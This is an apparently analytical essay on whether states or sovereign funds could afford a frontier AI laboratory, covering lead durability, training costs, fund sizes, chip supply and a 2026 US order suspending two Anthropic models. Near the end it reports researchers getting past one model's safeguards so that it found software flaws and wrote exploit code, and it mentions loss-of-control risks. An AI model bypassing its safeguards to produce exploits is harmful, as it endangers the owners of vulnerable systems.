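A state that relies on models released by others risks losing access to them. China could keep its next models private, and in July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on the Chinese models already available. A state that has stored the weights can keep using them, but they will become increasingly outdated. A domestic company following behind the frontier would at least provide new models. Leicht would tolerate limited support for such companies, provided that governments do not force businesses to buy from them or mistake them for future leaders.

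His *Moonshot* essay is much harsher and argues that a follower is useless in the emergency that is supposed to justify it. Some evidence for this comes from cyber security, where a defender may face attackers with better tools. In a test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models managed it six or seven times.

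Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a trailing model is "a floor, not parity". But much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding what to patch first, does not require the best model. Hospitals and tax offices also need a model to fall back on during a cut-off, and the one in June lasted nineteen days. Leicht himself recommends a shared European fallback, which makes sense for an interruption like that. His harsher view depends on the frontier being decisive. June was a poor test of that, because the withdrawal stopped some businesses mid-task but did not decide the fate of any industry or army.

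## Two views of what a lead in AI would be worth

Whether a country can safely trail the leader in AI depends on how much the best system is worth to its owner, and for how long. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' published opinions into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work and speeds up growth, but does not let one actor prevail over all the others. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of the AI, so it hardly matters who was ahead. Believers in dominance and extinction largely agree about how far and how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether its builders could control it.

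### How a lead could become permanent

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025), is one influential statement of the dominance doctrine. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling very capable AI. According to Aalborg University, which assigns the essay as course reading, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion.

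According to an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to be able to do any remote job by about 2027. It would then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people, would follow about a year later. Superintelligence would accelerate every branch of science and technology, giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage. AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness* adds that he imagines a century of discoveries in a decade, with robots taking over physical work, and thinks even a lead of months could be overwhelming.

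A lead of a few months in AI matters more when research is faster. Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and one country is six months ahead. Its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research then makes progress ten times faster, a six-month lead amounts to five doublings, and the leader's systems are 32 times as capable.

According to Amadori and colleagues, the doctrine holds that the gap could then only grow and rivals could never catch up. But in this example the rival is only six months behind, so if it can automate its own research, it will have the same systems six months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to do something the rival cannot undo, or if the rival never reaches the same stage, perhaps because it lacks the chips.

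Aschenbrenner is most confident about what a country could do if it alone had superintelligence. In his chapter abstracts, reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Article*, he writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that a war would be "no contest", even against a country with nuclear weapons. He is much less sure that any country will have superintelligence alone. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and finds it "plausible" that a lead of months could be decisive if AI research speeds up rapidly.

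Aschenbrenner also thinks the United States could lose its lead. He calls China a formidable adversary and complains that American laboratories treat security as an afterthought. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics, and that looser export controls and commercial deals do not fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected. So even on Aschenbrenner's account, a lasting lead depends on precautions that the United States does not seem to have fully taken.

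Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less confident that a lead would last. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to the best American models at lower cost, which raised doubts about American restrictions on chip sales to China. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that cheaper training helps the leaders too. If a new technique halves the cost of training, a model that solves 40 per cent of a set of coding tasks might cost $5 million instead of $10 million, but the leading companies still spend as much as before, or more, to get a better model. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of the same quality was falling to about a quarter each year, so DeepSeek's low cost was roughly in line with that trend.

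He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, it and the United States would both have such AI. If not, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. He called it unclear whether their monopoly would last. But because AI can eventually help build better AI, he saw "at least the possibility" of turning a temporary lead into a durable one, and wrote that they "might" stay ahead for a long time. He was much more certain that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China. Those controls would also hold back a competitor of his company, though he denies that they are a way to avoid competition.

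Part of Amodei's argument suggests that a lead in AI is less decisive than he implies. He thinks that if the two countries had equally good AI, China could still pull ahead, because it has a large industrial base and would probably direct more talent and money to military uses. If so, these advantages could presumably also make up for a slightly weaker model.

Amadori and colleagues quote a bolder prediction from an Anthropic fundraising pitch deck, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far none of the three incumbents has pulled far ahead of the other two, but no company from another country has caught up with them.

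Amodei has since become more worried about how fast AI is advancing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its successor autonomously. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer, and that developers must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. He still wants democracies to stay ahead of China, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), and accepts that the size of their lead limits how much they can slow down. On this view, a lead is useful partly because whoever holds it can give up some of it to work on safety. President Trump opposes any slowdown because, he says, "whoever wins AI wins".

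### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a different lesson from past industrial revolutions. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy gains most, even if the invention came from somewhere else. The usual account is that a country rises by inventing the technology and dominating the new industry around it. Ding's reason is that most of the economic gain comes decades later, after ordinary firms across the economy have worked out how to use the technology.

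Ding's explanation is engineering skill. A factory owner who buys a new kind of machine usually has to redesign the product and reorganise the work, and needs people who understand both the machine and the trade. A country needs many such people, most of them competent engineers rather than brilliant inventors. Ding therefore looks at how widely schools and universities teach the relevant skills, how closely researchers work with industry, and whether engineers share technical standards that let them build on each other's work.

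One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany had the strongest chemical industry and dominated the new trade in synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He gives much of the credit to machine tools, powered equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts. American manufacturers adopted them in one industry after another, from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineers agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws. Germany had excellent scientists, but practical knowledge of the machines was more widespread in the United States.

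The case is persuasive but not conclusive. The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of coal and iron, and there have been too few industrial revolutions to separate these causes.

The countries that lead in developing AI already seem to differ from those that lead in using it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), the UAE and Singapore had some of the highest shares of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, while the United States came 24th. The same article cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, in which only 7 per cent used AI significantly. The firms named a lack of AI skills more often than any other barrier to wider use. These findings fit Ding's theory, although the usage figures include casual use, and high usage does not prove that a country is getting richer.

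China seems to be pursuing this kind of advantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese national programs to put AI into manufacturing, health care and government services, at a time when China's top models are several months or more behind American ones.

Ding's theory would be a reason for a Gulf state to spend on engineers and training before spending on a frontier laboratory. That might make the country richer, but it would not make it dominant, because a small country that uses AI very well still produces less than a large one that uses it fairly well.

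Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's expectations could reply that AGI, unlike electricity, would do the engineering needed to put it to use. If AI could redesign the factory and retrain the staff, a shortage of human skill would no longer slow its adoption. Ding's theory would then describe today's AI much better than the AI Aschenbrenner has in mind. The theory also assumes that other countries can get the technology. A buyer can keep using a machine tool it owns, but the US government can cut foreign users off from a model, as it did in June 2026.

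### Why the leader may not stay ahead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) argues against dropping safety rules to win an AI race. He says this policy makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, and he calls this the durable lead assumption. Defenders of the assumption say that rivals cannot match the leader's data centres or buy the best chips, and that customers find it costly to leave a company once they have built their business on its software.

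Abiri replies that the United States' lead shrank even though it had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and nearly twelve times as much private AI investment. On a ranking based on users' votes, the lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. He attributes this to falling costs, the publication of models, leaks, and researchers who take their general know-how to new jobs. Confidentiality agreements can protect a specific secret, but not an experienced researcher's knowledge of what tends to work.

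Abiri and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from DeepSeek. Abiri compares its $6 million training cost with roughly $100 million for American competitors, and concludes that clever methods can overcome a shortage of good chips. Amodei answers that the $6 million covers a single model, while DeepSeek reportedly owned about $1 billion worth of chips. Amodei's argument is more convincing, and Abiri himself notes that the overall development cost was probably much higher. But Amodei also put DeepSeek's model close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Both men therefore think a Chinese company was less than a year behind, but they disagree about whether it could stay that close.

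Abiri's figures come from a period when followers could study the leaders' products and people still did most of the research. They are good evidence that leads eroded in 2024, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI does the research. He also concedes that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His case therefore depends both on leads being short and on the leader being unable to do much with one.

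In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even in the more extreme future, a small lead might not bring dominance. AI at level 30, say, might defeat level 15 but not level 29. They think people who want to race imagine a level of AI that defeats everything below it. Without such a level, the leader would need a large gap, which may be hard to get. If each extra dollar of computing buys less progress, advancing the frontier becomes harder than catching up, especially when followers can distil the leader's models. A well-resourced state could also steal the model weights. On a scale of five security levels, AI companies are generally thought to be at two or three, and only the top level would keep out the most capable states.

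A rival that feared subjugation might turn to sabotage. A very rapid speed-up in AI research might not help the leader either, because it would make losing control of the AI more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. Better algorithms might keep progress going without more chips, and AI might help companies protect their model weights.

They then use a simple game to examine whether a country should race, which means putting speed ahead of other goals to reach AGI first. They score each outcome by how good it is for a country, starting with scores that reflect the case for racing, and then lower two of them.

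| What two rival countries do | Scores on the case for racing | Scores after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

The original scores create a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race because haste makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. They lower the score for racing alone because the winner may not gain dominance.

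With the new scores, a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. A nervous government would therefore probably race anyway. If winning alone were worth even slightly more than mutual restraint, the prisoner's dilemma would return.

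They make a better argument outside the table, that one country's decision affects the other's. A government that starts racing may convince its rival to race too, while inspections and penalties could make restraint safer. Similarly, a large new state-backed laboratory might speed up the competition its sponsors were afraid of losing.

### Where the two views part

Much of the dispute is about how fast rivals can pick up the leader's methods. A lag of several months is consistent with both views. The value of a lead depends on whether the leader can gain a lasting advantage before rivals catch up, and on whether the lag grows, as Leicht expects, once laboratories keep their best models to themselves. If AI also did most of the research, fewer people would know the methods and be able to take them to another company. Rivals would then rely more on theft, which would favour states with strong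 intelligence services over rich newcomers without them.

The two sides also disagree about how strongly AI feeds back into the economy that produces it. Forethought's scenario depends on growth that continues to fund more chips, power and robots. Estimates of how much existing AI adds to growth are far more modest. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labour productivity. Over a decade, the higher estimate would make output per hour about a fifth larger than without AI. That would be a substantial advantage if only one country had it, but far short of world domination. Neither estimate covers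 AGI, on which the case for a permanent lead depends.

Finally, they disagree about whether better AI would quickly produce a stronger army. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would transform industry as well as weapons. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Allan Dafoe, who draw on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies and think a quick conversion into military dominance rather unlikely. Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which have to be manufactured, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. A country with much better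 AI might therefore have to spend years building factories before it could use its advantage, giving its rivals time to catch up.

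## What a frontier program would cost and who could pay

A latecomer has to pay for its attempt to reach the frontier before it knows what a lead in AI would be worth. Published cost figures range from about $6 million for a single DeepSeek model to the $500 billion Leicht allows for a whole organisation.

### The final training run

The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate its cost with a simple formula:

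cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its theoretical speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu put it at 15 to 35 per cent for most training, and they assume an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, would need about 110 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $220 million. Europe's new EFAI laboratory should get slightly less than 110 million chip-hours in a year.

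Estimates like this include only the cluster's cost for the hours the run uses. Suppose a company buys a $20 billion cluster that lasts five years and trains a model on it for three months. The estimate for the run would be $1 billion, but the company also had to raise the other $19 billion. An incumbent can spread that amount over its other models and its customers, which a newcomer doesn't have.

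The cost of the largest training runs is rising quickly, but the rate is uncertain. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that it had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. In a companion article, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), they expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year. Cost grows more slowly than the computing power used in these runs, which increases about fivefold a year, because each dollar buys about 49 per cent more chip performance than the year before.

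But Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's own database and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen only about tenfold since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is closer to doubling each year. If the most expensive run today costs $400 million, to pick a round number, then at the end of a four-year program it would cost about $6 billion at the slower rate and $60 billion at the faster one. Public data on recent runs is scarce, so neither estimate is very reliable.

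### What comes before it

A developer also pays for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only 9.6 per cent of it on the final training runs of models it released. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million.

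These shares are rough because they measure money rather than computing, and chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run. But if a final run accounts for about a tenth of spending on research computing, a $6 billion run in 2030 would imply about $60 billion a year of such spending, and a $60 billion run would imply $600 billion. Leicht's budget of $125 billion a year could support the first but not the second.

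A newcomer could save a lot of this money if it already knew what worked, but there is little evidence that followers manage this. A company that copied successfully should use a larger share of its research computing on final runs. MiniMax does, but its share drops to about 12 per cent when its Hailuo video models are excluded. That figure somewhat overstates the drop, because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the experiments behind those models. Z.ai's share looks similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter. Another Epoch AI analysis is more sceptical because both Chinese companies still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so whatever they copied did not remove the need to experiment.

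AI agents that write code and run experiments are a newer expense. OpenAI (2026) reported that in mid-August its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At $600 a day each, 3,000 people working 250 days a year would use $450 million of AI, and heavy users would push the total well above that. An incumbent runs its own agents at cost, while a newcomer would have to buy them from a competitor.

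### Leicht's budget, line by line

Leicht adds up what a whole program would need over four years, starting from nothing.

| Item | Cost, $ billion | How Leicht arrives at it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power |
| Interim computing | 25 | Rented chips and existing public supercomputers |
| Existing AI firms | 25 | Roughly half the sector outside the US and China |
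| Staff | 65 | Some 3,150 people, and the shares they would give up |
| Energy | 13 | $3 billion for electricity, $10 billion for grids and power plants |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | The first 18 months |
| Political support | 80 | Cheaper electricity, direct payments to people who lose out, money for host regions |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

So the sum is right, but Leicht calls the figures guesses. He says he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers for them "might be off by a lot", but he is fairly confident about the order of magnitude. Enough information is now public to check most of the line items.

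**Chips and data centres.** Leicht assumes that the project needs about as much computing capacity as one large American laboratory has already scheduled, but would use less of it to serve customers and more for research. The chips would come from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. Each is a little over twice as fast as the older H100, so 3 million of them would equal around 7 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, apparently for late 2025. The project would therefore be enormous by 2025 standards, though much less so by the time it was built.

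Leicht's price looks high. It works out at $50 billion to $55 billion per gigawatt, whereas Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI's gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, while Leicht's 5 to 6 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for overheads, his sites would hold 4.4 to 5.3 gigawatts of equipment and should cost about $170 billion to $200 billion. Leicht budgets at least half as much again because the project would be inexperienced and buying in a tight market. That margin seems generous but not absurd. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that even Anthropic pays "significantly more" for computing at short notice than under long contracts.

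**Interim computing.** Anthropic rents a cluster from xAI for $1.25 billion a month. At that price, $25 billion would cover twenty months. Epoch AI says a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the budget is roughly enough to rent one cluster of that size during construction.

**Staff.** Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers over four years, or nearly $17 million a year each. At the $5 million to $8 million a year he proposes to pay them, they would cost only $3 billion to $5 billion. Correcting the error saves at most $7 billion, which hardly matters in a budget this size.

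The $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff matters more. Leicht budgets an average of $3.3 million a year per person in cash, to make up for the shares in a future stock market listing that the project could not offer. If $1.5 million a year were enough, the staff cost would fall to $18 billion. But the headcount may be too low, since Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Leicht expects the project to need fewer because it would have no products to sell at first.

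**Energy.** Leicht's $3 billion is too low. At the American electricity price and utilisation in Epoch AI's cost model, powering 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres would cost $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year, so $3 billion would cover about one year at full size. Running at full size for two of the four years would cost $5 billion to $6 billion at American prices, or $10 billion to $19 billion at European prices, which can be two to three times as high.

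**Foreign AI agents.** A budget of $3 billion over 18 months provides about $2,500 per staff member per working day, four times the median at OpenAI. That looks ample now but could be tight by the time the project hires anyone, because OpenAI's median researcher was making only modest use of agents as recently as the start of the year.

Leicht describes the $80 billion for **political support** as "effectively a package of bribes". It is the second-largest line, and there is nothing comparable to check it against.

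A Gulf monarchy could probably do without most of the political payments, and it would have little reason to buy half of the AI firms in Europe and Canada. If it also paid Epoch AI's prices for its data centres, the remaining items in Leicht's budget would cost about $270 billion to $310 billion, or a little over $70 billion a year. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes a newcomer would pay no premium for data centres. The program could also cost more than Leicht's total of $500 billion, which includes no reserve for delays, no interest on borrowed money, and none of the subsidies he expects the company to need after its first frontier model.

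### What the incumbents can spend

Leicht's project would spend $125 billion a year, two and a half to three times as much as OpenAI or Anthropic spends on computing, but that lead might not last. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or almost $40 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's figure for 2026 is about three times its figure for 2025, and Epoch AI says Anthropic's spending is growing even faster, quadrupling each year. Even if OpenAI's spending only doubled each year from now on, it would pass $125 billion in 2028, when the newcomer's first large data centres might just be opening.

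Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). On top of the $895 billion, the company plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion on AMD's. This brings its planned spending to more than $1 trillion, about twice Leicht's budget, though over more years.

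Anthropic also has much of the money. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November its listing and private share sales raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $2 billion of that went to the founders for their own shares, leaving the company with about $237 billion before fees and fourth-quarter costs. Two years earlier, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) correctly estimated that frontier training by 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars, but wrongly claimed that no start-up could raise so much.

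The wider industry is spending even more. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI capital expenditure for the year at nearly $700 billion. But in June, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses bring in during the third quarter. They would then depend on savings, lenders and shareholders, and WGCU reports growing worry about an AI bubble.

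A crash would be the best opportunity for a state-backed newcomer. Chips and half-built data centres would get cheaper. Researchers would be easier to hire because Leicht's project has to compensate them for the shares they leave behind, and those shares would be worth less. A sovereign wealth fund with cash and no shareholders pressing it to cut spending could keep building while its competitors cut back. But the same crash would shrink the fund's own portfolio, and starting a $500 billion laboratory would take nerve just after investors had lowered their valuations of existing ones.

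### Which funds are big enough

Leicht's four-year budget would take very different shares of the main state funds. The figure for Mubadala's size comes from Dina. The other figures are rounded totals from 2023 to 2025. Those for Abu Dhabi's and Kuwait's investment authorities, GIC and Qatar's fund are outside estimates because these funds do not publish a full figure.

| Fund | Assets, $ billion | One year at $125 billion | All $500 billion |
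|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | 2,000 | 6% | 25% |
| China Investment Corporation | 1,300 | 10% | 38% |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | 1,000 | 13% | 50% |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | 1,000 | 13% | 50% |
| Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | 900 | 14% | 56% |
| GIC (Singapore) | 850 | 15% | 59% |
| Qatar Investment Authority | 525 | 24% | 95% |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | 385 | 32% | 130% |
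| Temasek (Singapore) | 325 | 38% | 154% |
| China's third national chip fund | 47 | 266% | 1,064% |
| China's national AI fund | 8 | 1,563% | 6,250% |

A fund of $1 trillion could pay the whole bill and still have money left. If it earned 5 per cent a year and paid out $125 billion at the end of each year, it would have about $680 billion after four years. Without the laboratory, it would have had more than $1.2 trillion. Counting lost returns, the laboratory would therefore cost the country a little over half a trillion dollars, nearly half of what the fund would otherwise have held.

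A fund's total assets overstate what it can spend soon. Norway's fund could raise the money most easily, because almost all of it is in listed shares and bonds. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority also keeps a large part of its portfolio in listed securities. Temasek has about half of its money in unlisted holdings, which take longer to sell. Most of the Saudi fund's money is invested at home, in companies and unfinished building projects that few foreigners would buy quickly. The fund invested about $57 billion in its priority sectors in 2024, less than half of what Leicht's project would need each year, and it had many other projects to pay for.

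New money flowing into the funds would help, but not enough. Norway has been adding tens of billions of dollars a year from oil and gas to its fund. Gulf governments usually spend their oil revenue on the budget first, and their funds get a share of what is left. Saudi Arabia has recently been running deficits, so its fund relies heavily on borrowing, the profits of the companies it owns and transfers of state assets. Oil revenue also depends on getting the oil to customers, and Hindustan Times was still reporting supply disruptions in the Middle East in November 2026.

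### What the owners would allow

A large fund cannot necessarily pay for a frontier laboratory, as Norway's shows. The fund invests only abroad, can buy hardly any unlisted companies, and may hold no more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any one company. The government's fiscal rule limits withdrawals to about 3 per cent of the fund a year over time, or around $60 billion, and the national budget already depends on that money. A frontier laboratory would need twice that amount on top. Parliament could change all these rules, but it would have to persuade voters to risk a quarter of their national savings on one company.

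Singapore has similar limits. The government may normally spend only up to half of the long-run real return it expects on its reserves, and it needs the president's approval to draw on reserves built up by earlier governments. GIC's $4.5 billion investment in Anthropic was about half a per cent of its estimated assets. One year of Leicht's project would cost nearly 28 times as much as that investment. Kuwait's main savings fund is for future generations, and withdrawing from it requires a law.

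Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi face fewer obstacles. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the Saudi fund and already uses it to build new cities and industries. Abu Dhabi can draw on several funds. Two of them, its investment authority and Mubadala, together hold nearly $1.4 trillion, so spending $125 billion in a year would use about 9 per cent of that. Of the states with large funds, Abu Dhabi probably comes closest to having both the cash and the freedom to spend it.

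So far, though, the emirate has chosen to spread the risk. According to Dina, MGX's fund of nearly $50 billion was the first for which it relied on outside investors, where once it would have put up the money itself. The whole fund would pay for less than five months of Leicht's project. The outside investors also expect a profit, and a pension fund's agreement to buy shares in several AI companies does not commit it to financing a national laboratory that may never earn anything.

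China is a different case because it already has developers close behind the frontier. Its dedicated chip and AI funds are far smaller than Leicht's budget, and the China Investment Corporation exists mainly to invest foreign currency abroad. But the size of its AI fund is a poor measure of what China could pay, because Beijing could turn to the state banks, local governments and the big technology companies if it wanted to spend $125 billion a year on one laboratory.

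A coalition of rich democracies would hardly need a fund. The European Union, Canada and Australia together produce roughly $24 trillion a year, so $125 billion would be about half a per cent of their output. Leicht notes that Germany has taken on special debt packages of a similar size, and that middle powers spent hundreds of billions on Covid and the energy crisis. For Saudi Arabia, whose economy is a little over $1 trillion, the same sum would be more than a tenth of output.

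### Paying for the next model

Leicht thinks reaching the frontier would help "for about three months". After that, the newcomer would have to pay for another model. Under Epoch AI's cost model, running 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres and replacing the chips as they wear out would cost $37 billion to $45 billion a year, including a return on capital. If the chips became obsolete in three years, the cost would rise to $57 billion to $69 billion a year. Either amount would only keep the laboratory the same size while its competitors grew.

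The incumbents cover most of these costs from sales. According to Nolan, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only $567 million less than its $17.5 billion of operating expenses, which included a $2 billion non-cash charge for charitable donations. A state laboratory with the same expenses and no customers would have needed $17.5 billion from its owner in three months, or $70 billion a year. A laboratory without customers would spend slightly less, because some of Anthropic's expenses come from serving them, but it would also learn less about what people want from a model.

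A state-backed investor could try to win customers later, but following the leaders closely does not seem to bring in enough revenue to fund a frontier program. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Based on the two companies' annualized revenue this autumn, that is around $15 billion a year, split among six companies. Prices are also falling. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. An incumbent can absorb that while its sales are growing by nearly half in three months.

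The guaranteed government market in Leicht's plan would bring in some revenue, but much of it would come from the same treasury that funds the program. Leicht compares this to keeping an important defence contractor alive. On that comparison, the $500 billion would cover only the cost of entry, and the owner should expect to keep paying at least $40 billion a year until foreign customers switch to its models.

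## Chips, electricity and the consent of other governments

Even with all of Leicht's $500 billion in cash, a fund could not simply order 3 million AI chips, because a few companies control the supply and the United States can forbid the sale. Data centres and power connections also take years to complete, however much money is available.

### Who makes an AI chip

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machine produces this light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second, and guides it to the wafer with mirrors because a glass lens would absorb it. A fabrication plant builds up the chip layer by layer over several months. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside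 the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The company that designs and sells the chip usually has no factory.

| Step | Leading companies | Country | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | None |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan | Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States), both well behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | South Korea | Micron (United States) |
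| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | United States | AMD and Google (United States), Huawei (China) |

No country controls the whole supply chain, and Brookings argues that neither the United States nor China could build its AI industry alone. But the United States has the most power over who gets the chips, because it claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, and TSMC's factories use a lot of American equipment and software. Nvidia therefore still needs Washington's permission to sell a chip made in Taiwan to a customer in Riyadh.

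A rich newcomer could offer to pay more, but TSMC's big customers book its capacity well ahead, and a new factory takes years to build. Leicht worries that Nvidia may not have enough chips for all its best customers, even if the US government doesn't object. The newcomer could design its own chip, but that would take a few more years, and the chip would need the same factories and memory, and probably the same permission.

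The United States already has most of the world's AI chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in late 2025 it had about 75 per cent of AI computing capacity, while China had 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They count the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. These totals are far too low, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million. The shares are probably more accurate, though they could also be wrong if the count misses a larger fraction of the chips in one country than in another.

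### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

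The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It called the affair a misunderstanding and said other public models could find the same flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that every model it had tested could reproduce the exploit, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted to resume selling the model.

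The order also stretched the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by an American law firm, says the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or remote use of software as an export. The department had published three opinions saying that such use was not an export. It relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some grounds for concern, but finds no precedent for applying such a rule to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

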